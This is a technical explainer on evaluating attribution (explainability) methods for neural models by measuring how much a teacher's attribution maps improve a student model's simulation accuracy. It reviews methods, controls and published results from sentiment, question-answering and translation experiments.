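# Judging attribution methods by what a student model learns from a teacher's attribution maps

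## What is being tested when a student learns from a teacher's attribution maps?

An attribution map scores each part of a model's input, such as a word or pixel, by how much it mattered to the model's output. There are many attribution methods for computing these maps, and two methods often produce quite different maps for the same output of the same model. Since 2020, researchers have been comparing methods by having one model, the student, learn from the maps of another, the teacher. They measure how much the maps improve the student's predictions of the teacher's outputs.

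Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, print a film review that makes a good example. The reviewer reports that newspaper critics found the film "unfunny and dreadfully boring" and disagrees with them. Human annotators picked out "they couldn't be more wrong" and "this is one to see" as the phrases that would encourage someone to watch it. Now suppose that a sentiment model, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, outputs "positive" for this one. An attribution map of that output is a list of about 75 scores, one per word. Part of it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

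| they | couldn't | be | more | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Experimenters often simplify the list by giving the top tenth of the words a 1 and the rest a 0. In this review, seven or eight words would get a 1. A different method applied to the same model and review might pick "enjoyable", "good" and "critics" instead. Rereading the review can't show which map is right, because the question is which words mattered to the model.

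### How the methods compute a score

A language model first turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The gradient of the output with respect to that vector measures how fast the output would change if those numbers shifted slightly. The gradient norm method uses the length of the gradient as the word's score. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's vector (a dot product), so the score also reflects the size and sign of the numbers in the vector.

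Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a one-variable network that computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though only x could have raised the output.

Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of part i is

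(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. That averages to ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. This holds in general: the scores of all the parts add up to F(x) − F(x′).

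DeepLIFT also measures change from a chosen starting point. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, record every unit's value on a reference input and on the actual input. They then pass the differences back from the output to the input in a single sweep, using rules that make the contributions sum to the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule does not hold for these differences as it does for gradients. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different DeepLIFT maps.

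Layer conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, extends integrated gradients to units inside the network. Pruthi and colleagues compute it at the teacher's first layer and combine the results into one score per word.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes random words from the input, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. The map consists of the linear model's weights for the words it keeps.

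Attention weights and value zeroing are specific to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer rebuilds every word's vector as a weighted mix of vectors from the words around it, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. Using them as a map takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces them. But the mixing is only one step in the layer, and Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, point out that the weights tend to concentrate on uninformative words. Their alternative, value zeroing, sets what word j contributes to the mix (its "value vector") to zero and leaves the proportions unchanged. It then measures how much another word, i, drew on word j by how far word i's vector has moved by the end of the layer, using cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle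 between the old and new vectors).

### How far the maps disagree

Pruthi and colleagues ran seven of these methods, all except value zeroing, on a sentiment model. They kept the top 10% of words from each map and computed the fraction of these words that each pair of methods had in common.

| | Gradient × input | LIME | DeepLIFT | Layer conductance | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
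| Gradient norm | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| LIME | | | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepLIFT | | | | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer conductance | | | | | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | | | | | | 0.24 |

Of the 21 pairs of methods, 20 have overlaps between 0.11 and 0.30, while words picked at random would overlap with any method's choice by 0.10. In a 200-word review, each method marks 20 words, so an overlap of 0.2 means that two methods share four words, compared with two expected by chance. The remaining pair, layer conductance and integrated gradients, has an overlap of 0.49. These two methods are closely related, but they still differ on about half of the words they mark. LIME's overlap with every other method is barely above chance.

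Some of this disagreement may be error, but some arises because the methods define "mattered" differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, the one that limits the output. A cost-sharing rule from economics changes the numbers from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, averages the effects over both orders, and gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

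They also explain why the obvious checks are inconclusive. One could alter the high-scoring pixels and see whether the output drops, but it may drop only because the altered image is unlike any in the training data. One could check whether the scores fall inside an outline that a person drew around the object, but the model may be using the background. An odd-looking map may result from the model, the method or the altered data, and no empirical test they could think of could distinguish these causes.

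### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

People who call an attribution map good may mean that it is plausible or that it is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a map means how closely it matches what a person would have marked. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model arrived at its output, which for a map means how accurately it shows what the output depended on. A map that marks "this is one to see" is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model relied on that phrase. The model may instead have relied almost entirely on "enjoyable".

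An explanation can be faithful to a model without convincing people, and the reverse is also possible. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity partly by the word "Posting", which was common in one group but had nothing to do with religion. A map that marks "Posting" looks wrong to a person but is right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the reverse case, and imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the forecast. They argue that people cannot detect this by inspecting explanations, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, and want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is.

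Most experiments with students and teachers instead measure simulatability, which is how well a person or another model can predict a model's outputs when given an explanation. The word's meaning has changed. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used it for a property of the model itself, which is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This is possible for a short decision tree but not for a large neural network.

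In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed an experiment called "forward simulation" that applies the idea to explanations. A person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. If the model classifies a glowing review as negative, the correct answer is "negative".

Hase and Bansal (2020) argue in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that this design is flawed because many explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, includes a predicted probability. They therefore showed people explanations for one set of inputs and asked them to predict the model's outputs on another. An explanation then helps only if people can learn something from it that applies to new inputs.

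Replacing the person with a trained model makes the experiment much cheaper, and the model can train on thousands of examples. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is an old technique called knowledge distillation, which engineers use mostly to compress a large model into a smaller one. Here the experimenters add the teacher's maps to the training material. They measure the student's simulation accuracy, which is the share of unseen inputs on which its output matches the teacher's, and compare it with that of a student trained without maps. Doshi-Velez and Kim call tests without people "functionally grounded" and say they are most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the stand-in.

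Such an experiment ranks attribution methods, and a different student may produce a different ranking. Agreement between two rankings is usually measured with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one student's scores give the order attention, integrated gradients, LIME, and another's give attention, LIME, integrated gradients, the rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, three items allow only four values (1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1), so tau is a coarse measure for short lists.

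### Three tests that use the same maps

Published experiments put maps to three uses that are easy to confuse.

| Test | What the second model has when it is scored | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Maps in training only | The input | Its output with the teacher's |
| Maps at test time too | The input and the map for that input | Its output with the teacher's, or with a human reference |
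| Map reproduction | The input and the output | Its map with the teacher's |

Pruthi and colleagues give the student maps only during training, so it sees just the text of each new review. If training with the maps raises its accuracy, the student has learned something from them about how the teacher treats reviews in general.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, also supply the map at test time, so the student receives each new sentence along with its map. Their teachers translate into English from German, French or Arabic, and each map is a grid with a score for every pair of source word and English word. This design tests how much a map reveals about one output to a student that knows how to use it. The student can do well without having learned anything general about the teacher. A map can also help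 simply by giving away the answer, which researchers call leakage. That is a real risk here because the experimenters compute each grid using the finished translation.

The same paper also tests whether a separate transformer, the Attributor, can reproduce the teacher's map from a sentence and its translation. One of its scores is Kendall's tau, computed over the three source words that matter most to each English word in the teacher's map. The test measures how regular the maps are, because the Attributor is given only the two sentences.

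A training-only experiment scores a student only on how often it matches the teacher's outputs, even if the student also learns to predict the maps as a side task. Scoring the map predictions instead could reward an uninformative method. For example, a method that marked the first eight words of every review would produce maps that any network could reproduce perfectly, but a student would learn nothing about the teacher from them.

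## How does the test work when the student sees maps only during training?

Pruthi and colleagues introduce their protocol with the example of a university admissions committee. An applicant wants to know how the committee decides, so she studies past applications and their outcomes. Suppose the committee had also explained each past decision. Good explanations would help her predict its decisions on new applications, and the size of that improvement measures how useful they were. A remark such as "We received far too many applications" would not help, because it fits any rejection, and neither would restating the decision, which she already knows.

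Pruthi and colleagues posted the first version of the protocol in December 2020, and it appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2022. Researchers have since reused it with images and larger language models.

### Two training sets and one score

The teacher is a trained model f_T, which gives the output f_T(x) for an input x. The experimenters take n inputs, record the teacher's output ŷᵢ = f_T(xᵢ) for each, and use an attribution method to compute a map eᵢ of that output. This gives them two training sets:

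D = {(x₁, ŷ₁), …, (xₙ, ŷₙ)}

M = {(x₁, e₁, ŷ₁), …, (xₙ, eₙ, ŷₙ)}

One copy of the student trains on D, which has no maps, and another copy trains on M. Call the resulting models f_D and f_M. Both then receive new inputs without maps and predict the teacher's outputs. The simulation accuracy of a student f_S is

A(f_S, f_T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

The term in braces is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they differ, and E is the average over the test inputs. The gain from the maps is A(f_M, f_T) − A(f_D, f_T). If f_D matches the teacher on 850 of 1,000 test inputs and f_M matches it on 880, the gain is 3 percentage points.

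When the teacher is a model, the student is trained and scored on the teacher's outputs rather than the true labels. The sentiment teacher in these experiments classified 93.5% of its test reviews correctly. A student that always gave the true label would match the teacher on only about 93.5% of the reviews, and to do better it would have to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. The students' reviews all come from the teacher's test set, so the students learn from its outputs on reviews it did not see in training.

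Unlike the design of Nourbakhsh and colleagues, a test that shows the student maps only during training rules out the most direct form of leakage. A label-coding map encodes the teacher's output, but the student already has that output during training and has no map to decode at test time.

### How a student takes in a map

The student must work without maps at test time, so the experimenters put the maps into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, rather than into the student's input. Without maps, the loss is the sum of −log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) over the training inputs, where p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's output ŷᵢ for the input xᵢ. The sum is close to zero when these probabilities are close to one. Pruthi and colleagues add the maps to this loss in three ways.

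**Attention regularisation** works for students that have attention weights. The experimenters turn the map into proportions that add up to 1, with equal shares for the marked words and a tiny constant for the rest. They then penalise the student for any difference between these proportions and its own attention. In a transformer student, they use the attention that goes out from a special marker at the start of the text, because the classifier reads the marker's vector to produce its output. They take these weights from the last layer and average them over its attention heads, the parallel sets of weights that each layer computes. The loss becomes

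−Σ log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) + λ Σ KL(mapᵢ ‖ attentionᵢ)

where λ sets how much the maps count. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

KL(m ‖ a) = Σⱼ mⱼ ln(mⱼ / aⱼ)

The penalty is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Pruthi and colleagues print it with a minus sign, so minimising the loss as written would drive the student's attention away from the map. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) restate the protocol with a plus sign in *Learning to Scaffold*.

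For example, the entire input could be "they couldn't be more wrong", with a map that marks "couldn't" and "wrong". The table gives the penalty for three possible states of the student's attention, calculated without the tiny constant.

| | they | couldn't | be | more | wrong | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | |
| Even attention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
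| Attention on both marked words | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Attention on "wrong" only | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

For even attention, the sum is ½ ln(0.5/0.2) + ½ ln(0.5/0.2) = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Moving most of the attention to the two marked words cuts the penalty to ln 1.25, or 0.22. In the last row, the marked words again receive a total of 0.80 of the attention, but "couldn't" gets almost none, so the penalty is slightly higher than for even attention. The student therefore has to attend to every marked word, but how it divides the remaining attention among the unmarked words hardly matters.

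**Multitask learning** also suits students without attention. The student gets a second task, which is to predict for each word whether the teacher's map marks it. Both tasks share one encoder, the part of the network that turns the text into vectors. On top of it sit a classifier for the output and a labelling head for the map. The head is a conditional random field, a model that scores a whole sequence of marks at once, so that the mark on one word can depend on the mark on its neighbour. The loss is

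−Σ [log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + log p(eᵢ | xᵢ; φ, θ)]

where θ stands for the shared encoder's parameters and φ for those of the labelling head. Any benefit has to come through θ. If learning to predict the marks produces vectors that also help with the output, simulation accuracy rises. If the marks have nothing to do with how the teacher classifies, there should be no gain. At test time the experimenters score only the classifier.

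**The attention alignment loss** is for question answering, where the student finds the answer in a passage. Each explanation consists of pairs of phrases that refer to the same thing, one from the question and one from the passage. For the question "who plays mabel 's voice on gravity falls", the pairs link "mabel" to "Mabel Pines" and "gravity falls" to "Gravity Falls" in a passage about the actress Kristen Schaal. Converting the pairs into a list of marked words would lose these links, so Pruthi and colleagues use the pairs directly. They measure how much attention each question phrase gives to the passage phrase it is paired with, average this over the pairs, and add a penalty of −λ log(average) to the loss. If the two pairs receive 0.1 and 0.3 of the attention, the average is 0.2 and the penalty is 1.61λ. Raising the first pair to 0.5 raises the average to 0.4 and lowers the penalty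 to 0.92λ.

### Making the comparison fair

A method that marked half of every review would give the student more to learn from than one that marked three words, so Pruthi and colleagues keep only the top 10% of words from each map, although this discards some information. When they gave students the teacher's complete attention weights instead, accuracy rose by 0.9 points with 500 training examples, but by only 0.1 with 2,000. They compare only explanations of the same format, because they see no ready way to ensure that different formats, such as marked words and written sentences, convey comparable amounts of information.

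The explanations must also be in a format that people can read. Otherwise the best "explanation" would be the complete list of the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. A student could copy them and reach 100% simulation accuracy, but nobody would understand the teacher any better. Pruthi and colleagues do accept the weights as a reasonable explanation of a linear model with few parameters. As a second safeguard, they include students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, so these students can't copy the weights.

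The gain depends on the student as well as the maps, so ideally the score would be an average over all possible students and training set sizes. Pruthi and colleagues approximate this average with four students for the sentiment task. Two are versions of BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of general text, and the smaller one has the same architecture as the teacher. The other two are BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions, one with an attention mechanism and one without.

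Finally, the students need room to improve. Fernandes and colleagues describe the student as deliberately constrained, either simpler than the teacher or trained on less data. In their sentiment experiments, the teacher trained on 25,000 reviews and the students on 500 to 2,000. With so few examples, identical students can differ noticeably in accuracy by chance, so the researchers trained five students with different random seeds for each setting and reported the median.

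### A check with human teachers

If students gained nothing from any explanation, the reason could be the way they learn from it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore first tried explanations they had good reason to trust. They used phrases that human annotators had marked in film reviews, such as "this is one to see", and phrase pairs that human experts had chosen for question answering. The student was the smaller BERT.

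The score for question answering is F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the student's words that appear in the teacher's answer and the share of the teacher's words that appear in the student's. If the teacher answers "Kristen Joy Schaal" and the student answers "Kristen Schaal", the shares are 1 and 2/3, and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the scale below.

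| Task and score | Training examples | No explanations | Multitask learning | Attention regularisation | Attention alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 | |
| | 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 | |
| | 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 | |
| Questions, F1 | 500 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 31.2 | 37.3 |
| | 1,500 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| | 2,500 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 54.0 |

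In sentiment analysis, attention regularisation raised accuracy by 6.0 points with 600 examples and by 2.9 with 1,200. Multitask learning had no effect at 600 examples and added 1.4 points at 1,200, probably because the student first has to learn the marking task. In question answering it gave no consistent benefit, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect it needs more than the 2,500 examples they had. The alignment loss was the most effective, with a gain of 8.4 points at 500 examples. It beat attention regularisation at every training-set size, so the student learned something from the links between phrases that it did not learn from the marks alone.

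The experimenters then removed each of the annotators' marks with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained students on the damaged versions. The correlation between the amount of damage and the students' performance was −0.72, where −1 would mean that performance fell in a perfectly straight line as damage increased. Pruthi and colleagues call the amount of damage "an admittedly simple notion of explanation quality". It is also lenient, because removing marks makes a map incomplete but never marks a wrong word. The experiment therefore does not show how students react to a misleading map.

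Another difference is that, with human teachers, the student learns to predict the true labels instead of a model's outputs. Annotators marked evidence of what the reviewer thought of the film, so a student that learns to look for such evidence gets better at the task itself. A model, however, may base its outputs on evidence that no annotator would mark. The check therefore shows that these students can benefit from good annotations, but a gain with a model's maps could still come from general hints about the task rather than anything specific to that model.

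### What happens as the training set grows

The question-answering experiment with a model as teacher used SpanBERT, a relative of BERT. Its developers had trained it to give both an answer and the phrase pairs behind it. Because the pairs are an output of the model rather than of an attribution method, the experiment tests the protocol but does not measure how good integrated gradients or LIME are. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT students on up to 16,000 examples and obtained these F1 scores.

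| Training examples | No explanations | Attention regularisation | Attention alignment | Gain from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 32.9 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 37.7 | 42.8 | 46.9 | 9.2 |
| 4,000 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 55.5 | 2.9 |
| 16,000 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 0.6 |

The kind of explanation stayed the same throughout, but its measured value fell from almost 8 points to 0.6 points at 16,000 examples. Pruthi and colleagues treat the remaining 0.6 points as no benefit.

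The same thing happens with images. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) trained a student image classifier to match a larger teacher on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The student learned to match the teacher's outputs and its GradCAM maps, which are coarse heat maps of the image regions that count towards a category. With 50 training images per category, about 4% of the collection, matching the maps as well as the outputs raised agreement with the teacher by 6.2 points, from 55.5% to 61.7%. The gain fell to 1.3 points with 200 images per category and 0.4 with the full collection.

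The student is trained to match the teacher's output for each input. With enough examples of inputs and outputs, it can learn to do this without maps, as closely as its architecture allows, so maps can only help it learn from fewer examples. They can help a lot because a map can convey much more information than an output. The output "positive" or "negative" conveys at most one bit, while a choice of 20 words out of 200 can convey about 90. Most of those bits may be useless to the student, but a few that point to the right words can replace many examples.

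Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Privileged information is what a learner has only during training, such as an oncologist's report on a biopsy image when the finished classifier will see only images. In their analysis, a student learning a hard task alone has an error at most about C/√n above the best it could achieve, where n is the number of examples and C grows with the flexibility of the model. With a teacher's help, the bound shrinks like 1/n^α, with α between ½ and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.001 with C = 1 takes a million examples at the rate 1/√n, but only a thousand at the rate 1/n.

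The faster rate means the gap between the two students eventually closes. Suppose that α is ¾ and the constants are 1. With 100 examples, the bounds are 0.10 without help and 0.03 with it, a difference of about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, they are 0.01 and 0.001, so the difference is only 0.9 points, although the helped student's bound is now a tenth of the other's. Lopez-Paz and colleagues conclude that a teacher is "most helpful in low data regimes". Their result applies to maps only by analogy, because the teacher in their analysis provides probabilities for each category. They also assume the faster rate rather than derive it.

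The theory also doesn't account for the difficulty of learning to use the explanations, which may be why gains do not always shrink from the start as training data grows. In the SpanBERT experiment, the gain from alignment was larger at 1,000 examples than at 250. With human phrase pairs, the gain from attention regularisation rose from 2.3 points at 500 examples to 3.6 at 2,500. Fernandes and colleagues saw a much steeper rise when they gave sentiment students maps made from the attention weights in the teacher's last layer. These students' accuracy was 0.8 points lower than that of students without maps at 500 reviews, 0.3 lower at 1,000 and 6.6 higher at 2,000, so a test that stopped at 1,000 reviews would have missed the benefit.

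A gain is best read as the number of training examples the maps save for a particular student and training set size. In the sentiment experiment with human teachers, the student with 600 marked reviews scored 81.5, slightly more than the 81.1 of the student with 1,200 unmarked ones, so the marks helped at least as much as 600 extra reviews. In question answering, 1,500 examples with phrase pairs did slightly better than 2,500 without. Comparing two attribution methods requires the same students and training set sizes, and even then the result may not hold at another size. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over varied students, sizes and ways of learning from the maps.

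*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) adapted the protocol to language models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The attribution method selected the most influential sentences or words, and a template turned these into a statement such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'". A student model with 3 billion parameters learned to write the teacher's answer followed by this explanation. Its loss was the loss on the answer plus λ times the loss on the explanation, and a control student was trained with λ set to zero. Both students wrote an answer and an explanation at test time, so they differed only in what they had been trained on.

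The templated explanations changed the share of answers that exactly matched the teacher's by between −1.0 and +0.2 points across three teachers. The selected words and sentences may have contained nothing useful about the teachers, or the student may have been unable to learn from them because they came after its answer. Explanations placed there can help only by changing the student's weights during training, as in multitask learning, which also failed to help BERT in question answering with a few thousand examples or fewer. However, when Hong and Roth trained the same kind of student on the step-by-step reasoning of one teacher, Llama-3-8B, exact matches rose by 15.3 points. The student could therefore learn from text placed after the answer, so the templates failed at least partly because of what they contained or how they presented it.

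## Which attribution methods score best, and does the ranking depend on the student?

Pruthi and colleagues made the first large comparison of attribution methods with this test. The teacher was BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, which was 93.5% accurate on IMDb film reviews. They gave maps from the seven methods, cut to the top 10% of words, to the four students described earlier. BERT-base, BERT-large and the BiLSTM with attention could learn from the maps by either attention regularisation or multitask learning, while the BiLSTM without attention could use only multitask learning. They tested each of these seven combinations with two training set sizes (1,000 and 2,000 reviews for attention regularisation, 4,000 and 8,000 for multitask learning), for 14 settings in total.

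The comparison had two controls besides the no-map control. In the random-map control, the student trained with maps that marked a random tenth of the words. In the label-coding control, the maps marked the first tenth of a review if the teacher's output was positive and the next tenth if it was negative.

The table gives simulation accuracy in four of the settings. The last column is the average gain over random maps in all 14.

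| Maps | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 2,000 reviews | BERT-large, attention regularisation, 2,000 | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation, 2,000 | BiLSTM without attention, multitask learning, 4,000 | Average gain over random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 95.2 | 95.4 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 94.4 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 1.4 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 94.1 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 |
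| LIME | 92.6 | 93.1 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 0.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4 | 94.2 | 83.5 | 74.8 | 0.5 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4 | 93.1 | 83.9 | 77.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 92.2 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 0.4 |
| Random | 92.4 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 0 |
| None | 92.6 | 93.0 | 82.1 | 71.1 | −0.4 |
| Label-coding | 88.3 | 92.7 | 72.4 | 77.4 | −2.6 |

Attention maps did best overall. They raised the BERT-base student's accuracy, measured as agreement with the teacher, from 92.6% to 95.2%, which cut its disagreements by about 35%. Integrated gradients cut them by about 14%, and LIME did not reduce them. Without maps, the same student needed 8,000 reviews to reach 94.9%, so attention maps improved accuracy more than 6,000 extra reviews would have.

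Integrated gradients and layer conductance tie for second place on average, which might be expected because they agree on about half of the words they mark. The other four methods scored only about half a point above random maps.

### Random maps as a control

Pruthi and colleagues report the largest gain from attention maps for the BiLSTM student without attention. With 4,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 71.1% without maps to 78.1% with them. But the same student reached 75.8% with random maps, which contain no information about the teacher, so only 2.3 of the 7.0 points gained depended on which words the maps marked.

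With DeepLIFT's maps, this student scored 74.8%, which is 3.7 points better than with no maps but 1.0 point worse than with random maps. A researcher who used only the no-map control would conclude that DeepLIFT's maps had taught the student something about the teacher.

Label-coding maps outperform the no-map control in 3 of the 14 settings, although Pruthi and colleagues state that these maps do not outperform it and take this as confirmation that their test is hard to game. In this setting, label-coding maps beat the control by 6.3 points and also beat four of the seven attribution methods. The paper marks DeepLIFT's 74.8 as significantly different from the control, but not the higher scores of the random and label-coding maps, so those two scores may have varied more between runs.

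Random maps may have helped the BiLSTM without attention because it was barely trained with 4,000 reviews. With 8,000 reviews and no maps, it reached 85.1%. Any second task may have helped it by regularisation, which means discouraging a network from fitting the quirks of its training examples.

There is a precedent in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020), which studied two methods for training models that answer questions about images to rely on the regions people consider relevant. One method raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. It still reached 48.1% when Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human markings with random ones, even if they drew new random regions on every pass through the data. Marking the irrelevant regions instead gave 48.0%.

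They explained that the extra penalty stopped the model from memorising which answers usually go with which questions. This helped because the test questions had a different mix of answers from the training questions. On a dataset where the mix stayed the same, the method lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Random markings therefore help only in some circumstances. The film-review results fit this, as random maps changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 points for the three students with attention.

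Changing the control doesn't change how the methods rank within a setting, because it shifts every method's gain by the same amount. It does change the size of the gains and whether a method shows a gain at all. Attention maps beat the no-map control by 1.3 to 7.0 points, depending on the setting. They beat random maps in all 14 settings, by a narrower 1.1 to 3.3 points.

### Attention maps and attention-based students

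When the student learns through attention regularisation, attention may score best simply because attention weights are the easiest kind of map for that student to copy. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention also does well with multitask learning, and even with the BiLSTM that has no attention mechanism.

The scores support the first half of this reply. If attention maps led because they were fed into the student's attention, their lead should shrink when the student learns from them through multitask learning instead. With the BERT-base student, they lead integrated gradients by 1.3 and 1.6 points under attention regularisation and by a similar 1.5 and 1.4 under multitask learning. The results for the BiLSTM with attention are the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Attention maps are first or tied for first with multitask learning at both sizes, but they fall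 0.9 points behind integrated gradients with attention regularisation at 2,000 reviews.

When the student is a BiLSTM without attention, attention maps score 1.4 points less than layer conductance at 4,000 reviews and 0.9 points more at 8,000. So a student without attention can use the information in attention maps, but the maps have a clear lead only with the BERT students. Those students are transformers, like the teacher, and compute their own attention weights whichever way they learn. A transformer's attention may therefore be easier for them to predict than other maps, even as a side task, and the BiLSTM results don't rule this out.

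An earlier experiment also moved attention weights into a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained an LSTM, a network in the same family as the BiLSTMs, to classify IMDb reviews. They then built a model that processes each word in isolation and combines the results using a set of weights. Its F1 was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's attention weights.

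They also trained a second LSTM to give nearly the same outputs as the first but with attention weights as different as possible. With those weights, the simple model scored only 0.700. Attention weights can evidently contain information useful to another architecture, but networks with nearly the same outputs can differ in whether their weights contain it. However, the simple model received the weights at test time and used them as attention, so the experiment does not show what a student without attention could learn from them in training.

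Fernandes and colleagues ran a second comparison on IMDb, with a small version of the transformer ELECTRA as the base model. The student received every map through its attention. The table shows the change in median simulation accuracy relative to the no-map control.

| Maps | 500 reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.3 | +2.3 | +5.2 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.3 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
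| Gradient × input | +3.1 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Gradient norm | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Gradient × input was the best of these methods with 500 reviews and the worst with 1,000. Integrated gradients, second on average in the earlier comparison, did worse than using no maps at the two larger sizes. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they converted the full list of scores into proportions instead of keeping only the top-scoring words. They also approximated the integral in integrated gradients with 10 steps, while Pruthi and colleagues used 50.

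Gradient norm maps can score slightly higher than attention maps even when the student learns through attention. In another of their tasks, the teacher predicted how good a machine translation was, and the score was the correlation between the student's predictions and the teacher's. With 8,400 examples, the median correlation was 0.79 without maps, 0.85 with attention maps from all layers and 0.86 with gradient norm maps. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested translation itself by injecting maps into the student's attention. Attention was again among the best methods, and integrated gradients gave smaller gains.

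### How stable the ranking is

Pruthi and colleagues describe the agreement between their students' rankings as moderate to high. They measured it with Kendall's tau.

| What varies | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Settings such as learning rate and network size, for the BiLSTM with attention | 0.95 |
| The way of learning, for the same student | 0.64 |
| The student, with attention regularisation | 0.65 |
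| The student, with multitask learning | 0.47 |
| All 21 pairs of the seven combinations | 0.52 |

The 0.95 does not match the printed ranks. Calculating tau from the ranks for the four new configurations, with the usual correction for ties, gives values between 0.49 and 0.87, with an average of about 0.66. Layer conductance, for example, has an average rank of 1.5 in one configuration and 4.5 in another. The values behind the 0.64 also vary widely. Switching the way of learning hardly changes the ranking for the BiLSTM with attention (0.89) but changes it a lot for BERT-base (0.35).

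Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two rankings agree on the order of 76% of pairs, compared with an expected 50% for unrelated rankings. The lowest value is 0.28, between BERT-large and the BiLSTM without attention, both with multitask learning. Even this may overstate how well the two students agree on the attribution methods, because the rankings also include controls. Of the 21 pairs formed by the seven methods, the two students' rankings agree on ten and disagree on nine, with two ties, which is about what chance would produce.

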